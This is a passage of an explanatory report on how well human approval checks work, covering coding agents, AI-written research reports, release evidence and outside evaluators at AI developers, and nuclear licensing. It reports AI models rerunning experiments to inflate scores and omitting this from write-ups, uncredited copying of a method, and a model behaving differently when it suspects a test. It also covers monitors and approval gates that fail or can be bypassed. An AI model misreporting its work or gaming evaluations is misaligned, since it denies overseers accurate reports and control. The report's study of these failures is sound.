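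The sample contains only sessions that the safety systems flagged, so the difference in rates does not show that the automated check prevents more than half of severe harm. Suppose that people run 10,000 sessions in each mode and that severe harm occurs in 63 of each. If the safety systems flag 1,000 of the manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the rate among flagged sessions is 6.3 per cent. If they flag 2,625 of the automated sessions, perhaps because blocked commands make a flag more likely, and again include all 63 harmful ones, the rate is 2.4 per cent, even though the risk per session is the same in both modes. The bias could also run the other way, and Anthropic has not published the figures needed to tell.

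Users had also chosen their own mode. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally will use manual approval for work that could cause severe harm. Early adopters of the automated check may have differed in other ways, such as better backups or more experience with agents. A session in manual mode could also include commands that the user's own rules had allowed, so a person may never have seen the harmful command.

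A fair comparison would randomly assign similar users to a mode and examine all their sessions or a random sample. The trial with 1,053 testers avoided the problem of users choosing their own settings by giving the same commands to people and to the check, but it used an artificial project.

### How developers say they check agents

Usage records show which button people pressed but not what they looked at before pressing it. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervised software agents. Twelve of the developers also worked at Microsoft. The developers described their own habits, and nobody counted the errors they missed.

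Most of the developers set limits on what the agent could do and worked out a plan with it at the beginning of a task, then reviewed the code at the end. They rarely watched it work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it completed quickly. This may help explain why Claude Code's users treat plans and prompts so differently, since a prompt interrupts the part of the work that these developers paid least attention to.

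Many of the reviewers relied on something easier to read than the finished code. Some judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Some read the test results instead of the code, occasionally after asking the agent to write the tests. Others skimmed the agent's summary of its changes or asked it to draw a diagram. One gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, though agreement is reassuring only if the two do not tend to make the same mistakes.

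With each of these habits, developers rely on an account of the source record, usually one the agent produced, instead of the record itself. The developers knew this, and several said that test results were only as good as the tests. They took these shortcuts because agents wrote more code than the developers could read, and because every correction could change other parts of the code and require another full review.

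The developers read code more closely when more was at stake. One said of code for a larger system, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." He expected colleagues to rely on him to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. But reading every line does not guarantee understanding. A third developer had reviewed all the code for a feature he released in Go, and the lines "looked legit" to him, but he had not known the programming language a month earlier.

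### What the successful checks have in common

The transcriptionists and the pilots who dealt with air traffic control had some of the best results in these records. In both cases, someone had information that did not come from the work under review. The transcriptionist had the recording and the controller knew what instruction she had given, so an error produced a mismatch they could see or hear. A nurse making a primed check, however, had to rely mostly on what her colleague told her.

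People can miss even a visible mismatch if they aren't looking for it. The doctors who signed notes full of question marks had a clear warning, but they had to fit corrections in between patients, whereas correcting text was the transcriptionists' whole job. Nurses, pilots and programmers also check while they are busy with other work. Having more time, or having checking as a main duty, may help people catch errors, but this is untested because none of these studies varied either one. Transcription errors may also be unusually easy to correct.

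Checks may also work better when people choose them. Double-checking was associated with fewer errors when nurses had decided for themselves that a dose needed it, and Claude Code's users often reject the plans they have asked to see. An organisation might therefore get more from a few checks that people consider worthwhile than from a rule that covers everything. But people can also choose to skip checks that matter. Nurses regard saline as harmless, so they might not check the bags on the goldfish ward, which were supposed to hold it, even though hanging a different clear fluid by mistake would be dangerous.

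## AI-written reports that people sign off at AI developers and in nuclear licensing

AI agents at AI companies now run experiments and write reports on the results, and staff may rely on these reports when they decide what to build next. The reports can be harder to check than code, because a report can be misleading even if every statement in it is true.

### Research reports that left out the reruns

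*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, describes a test of this kind of work. Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a better way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. The test compared their methods with SDPO, a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

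Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would sometimes produce a higher score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

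If a method has no effect and its scores vary from run to run along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true score, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Readers can allow for this if they know how many runs there were, but they will mistake the best score for a real gain if it is the only one they see.

Both write-ups also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on. Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" and that their main fault was omission. The omissions were visible in the transcripts, the source record. A manager with only the write-up would have had little reason to ask how many runs there had been.

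Newer models that probably knew SDPO from their training data did something similar. GPT-6 Astra based its method on a partial copy of SDPO without mentioning the technique, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO".

Testing a handful of models on one task cannot show how often models misreport. The earlier finding that agents' reports mention about one in 11 actions rests on more cases, but it doesn't measure misreporting either, since most actions, such as opening a file, don't belong in a report. It would be useful for an approver to know what share of reports omit something that would have changed the decision.

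Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it. Reviewers who already know the subject are better placed to do this. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Those authors had already worked on the same questions, and few approvers know a subject that well before they receive a report.

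### Who writes the evidence for a release

The decision to release a new model is an approval gate, and the developer's own staff produce most of the evidence for it. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated officer. These people can ask for the underlying results. The public gets a system card, a long document summarising the developer's tests, and Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports.

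Developers sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of misaligned behaviour causing catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. But the developer chooses which results to include and how much detail to give.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, identifies a gap in the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its automated audit transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 per cent. According to cheema, the card offers little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, or even in which direction.

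As a hypothetical example, suppose a model misbehaves in 3 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43 per cent of audits, it will misbehave in only 1.7 per cent of them. That count would be accurate but would understate the risk in ordinary use by more than two-fifths. If the model instead behaved worse when it suspected a test, the audits would overstate the risk.

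### Reading the public and private versions

An outsider can detect an omission by comparing what a company publishes with what it knows. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, has done this for several of Anthropic's reports.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, its central estimate of the factor was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

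The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so checking it for truth would have found nothing wrong. But it would also have been true if the estimate had been a factor of 1.2, so readers could not tell how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models available in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

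METR (2026) had criticised the February risk report more strongly, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the report's evidence was an internal survey on how staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The report also relied heavily on evidence that METR could examine but the public could not, such as internal tests and monitoring. METR was also given a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

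Outside reviewers can have an advantage over the original approver. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Whoever approved the release could not have had that evidence. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had missed, and suspected that there might be more.

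### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information because it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can require redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto the conclusions.

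The first large assessment under such access appeared in November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work. They estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method.

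Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

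This disclosure solves part of the problem in Dye's model, where a reader cannot distinguish an author who is hiding a result from one who has none. A redaction notice confirms that the evidence exists, but the reader still has to trust METR's reading of it, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce likewise writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

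The table compares three of the arrangements. The terms for Apollo come from its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), and from statements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
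| Length | Eleven weeks for the November assessment | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Non-public information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and staff statements that nobody has confirmed |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | Refused requests, and restrictions that affected its conclusions | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions |

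The rule on internal-only models is probably the most important difference. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. If Transluce found such a problem in an unreleased model, it would have to leave the finding out of its public report. The full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who oversee the company could at least read it.

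Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects the company from a report that rests on one person's mistaken remark. However, interviews can reveal things that documents do not. Much of what we know about the 2009 inspection at San Onofre comes from the inspectors' accounts of what they did and did not read.

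METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR chooses what to look for within the agreed access. This is better than a fixed list of questions from the developer, which could leave out the same things as its own tests.

OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It could still make models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

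### Whether a refusal stops anything

Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop a release. Programmers who review an agent's code can usually refuse it, but the software might not enforce their decision.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an approval queue meant to reserve certain decisions for a person. Jarmak's audit found that some components were missing, so scripts could skip the step where they should have waited for approval. The system also built commands without validating them, which made it less certain that the command that ran matched the proposal a person had read. Because of these flaws, even a reviewer who made the right decision every time might not have controlled the outcome.

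In another of Jarmak's systems, an automatic check was meant to block any change to the code until somebody had reproduced the fault that the change was supposed to fix. The check needed a particular program, and when that program was missing, the check let changes through, which engineers call failing open. A safer design would block every change until somebody restored the program, although people would then be under pressure to find a way round the check.

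Jarmak's test for such gates starts with the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed, and looks for evidence of each in a record of what the system actually did. The tester works in an isolated copy, so that a failed test cannot cause real damage. For the pump software, the test might go like this:

1. The engineer refuses the change, and the tester looks at the pump's controller to see which software it is running.
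2. The tester repeats this with each part of the approval system switched off in turn, and by every other route through which someone could install software.
3. The engineer approves the change, the tester alters one line, and the system should then require a new approval.
4. The tester lets a request time out and tries to reuse an old approval. Neither should install anything.
5. The tester asks the engineer what risk she thinks she is checking for, and compares her answer with what the gate controls.

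The first four steps don't require anyone to judge whether the change is good, so they are much easier than a test with seeded faults. They show only that a refusal works, so the engineer could pass all of them and still approve a pump that will not start on the backup generator.

Jarmak's audit covers one engineer's own systems and does not estimate how often gates fail elsewhere. It shows that gates can fail for ordinary reasons, since a single missing file disabled one of them.

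Even an approval step that works needs reviewers with enough time to use it. Jarmak cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week, all subject to human review, and notes that this figure doesn't measure how thorough the reviews are. At 20 minutes each, 1,300 reviews would take about 430 hours, which is a full week's work for nearly 11 people.

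Some teams therefore have a model review the code first. In one of Jarmak's projects, a change reached the human reviewer on the sixth attempt, with a quality score of 950 out of 1,000, above the threshold of 850. The number of attempts matters for the same reason as the reruns in Epoch AI's test. If a faulty change has a 20 per cent chance of passing each time and nobody fixes the fault, it has a 74 per cent chance of passing at least once in six attempts. The agent may have improved the code between attempts. The reviewer could see the number of attempts in the record and ask what had changed.

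### Drafting a reactor's licence application

Reactor developers must submit long safety documents to the regulator, and language models can draft them quickly. In July 2025 the US government's Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use Microsoft's AI tools to draft the engineering and safety analysis reports for construction permit and operating licence applications. The tools assemble text from existing technical material, and engineers are supposed to check and correct the drafts.

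The Diablo Canyon plant in California has used AI differently, to search its large archive of technical documents. A search tool can miss a document, but it sends the engineer to the source record, whereas an engineer who is given a finished draft has to decide for herself when to check the sources.

American law makes the applicant responsible for a reactor licence application, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. An authorised officer must sign the application under oath or affirmation, and its information must be complete and accurate. At Davis-Besse, the requirement for complete information did not help reviewers notice what was missing. The officer is also unlikely to have read every page, so the signature depends on engineers' earlier checks.

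In joint principles on AI published in 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators advised companies to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious the consequences of its failure would be. A drafting tool seems to have little autonomy because a person reviews everything it writes. But if the engineers read the drafts as hastily as some doctors read their dictated notes, the tool would in practice determine much of what the regulator sees.

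Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf criticised this use of AI in *Fission for Algorithms*, a November 2025 report from the AI Now Institute. They object to treating licensing as paperwork, because engineers discover hazards partly by building the safety argument. An engineer who has to explain in writing how a pump starts during a power cut may realise that nobody has tested it, which she might miss if she read a fluent AI-written explanation instead.

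Over time, the engineers may also become worse at checking. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less its operators practise the skills they need when it fails, and Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents. Engineers who have written many safety analyses can probably review a machine's draft well, but their successors may have read hundreds of drafts without ever writing an analysis themselves.

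The case for the tools is that much of a licence application is routine. Staff copy descriptions between documents, reformat tables and update references by hand, and they make mistakes. A machine may make fewer, and could leave engineers more time for analysis. They may not get that time, because the main attraction of the tools is speed. A presidential order of May 2025 also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors, so the regulator's reviewers may have less time to find what the engineers missed.

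Figures for hours saved do not show whether the human checks work. A laboratory could test the checks by giving reviewers drafts with deliberate faults, including some that lack a required analysis. The test should also cover the short documents used to screen changes under the 50.59 process.
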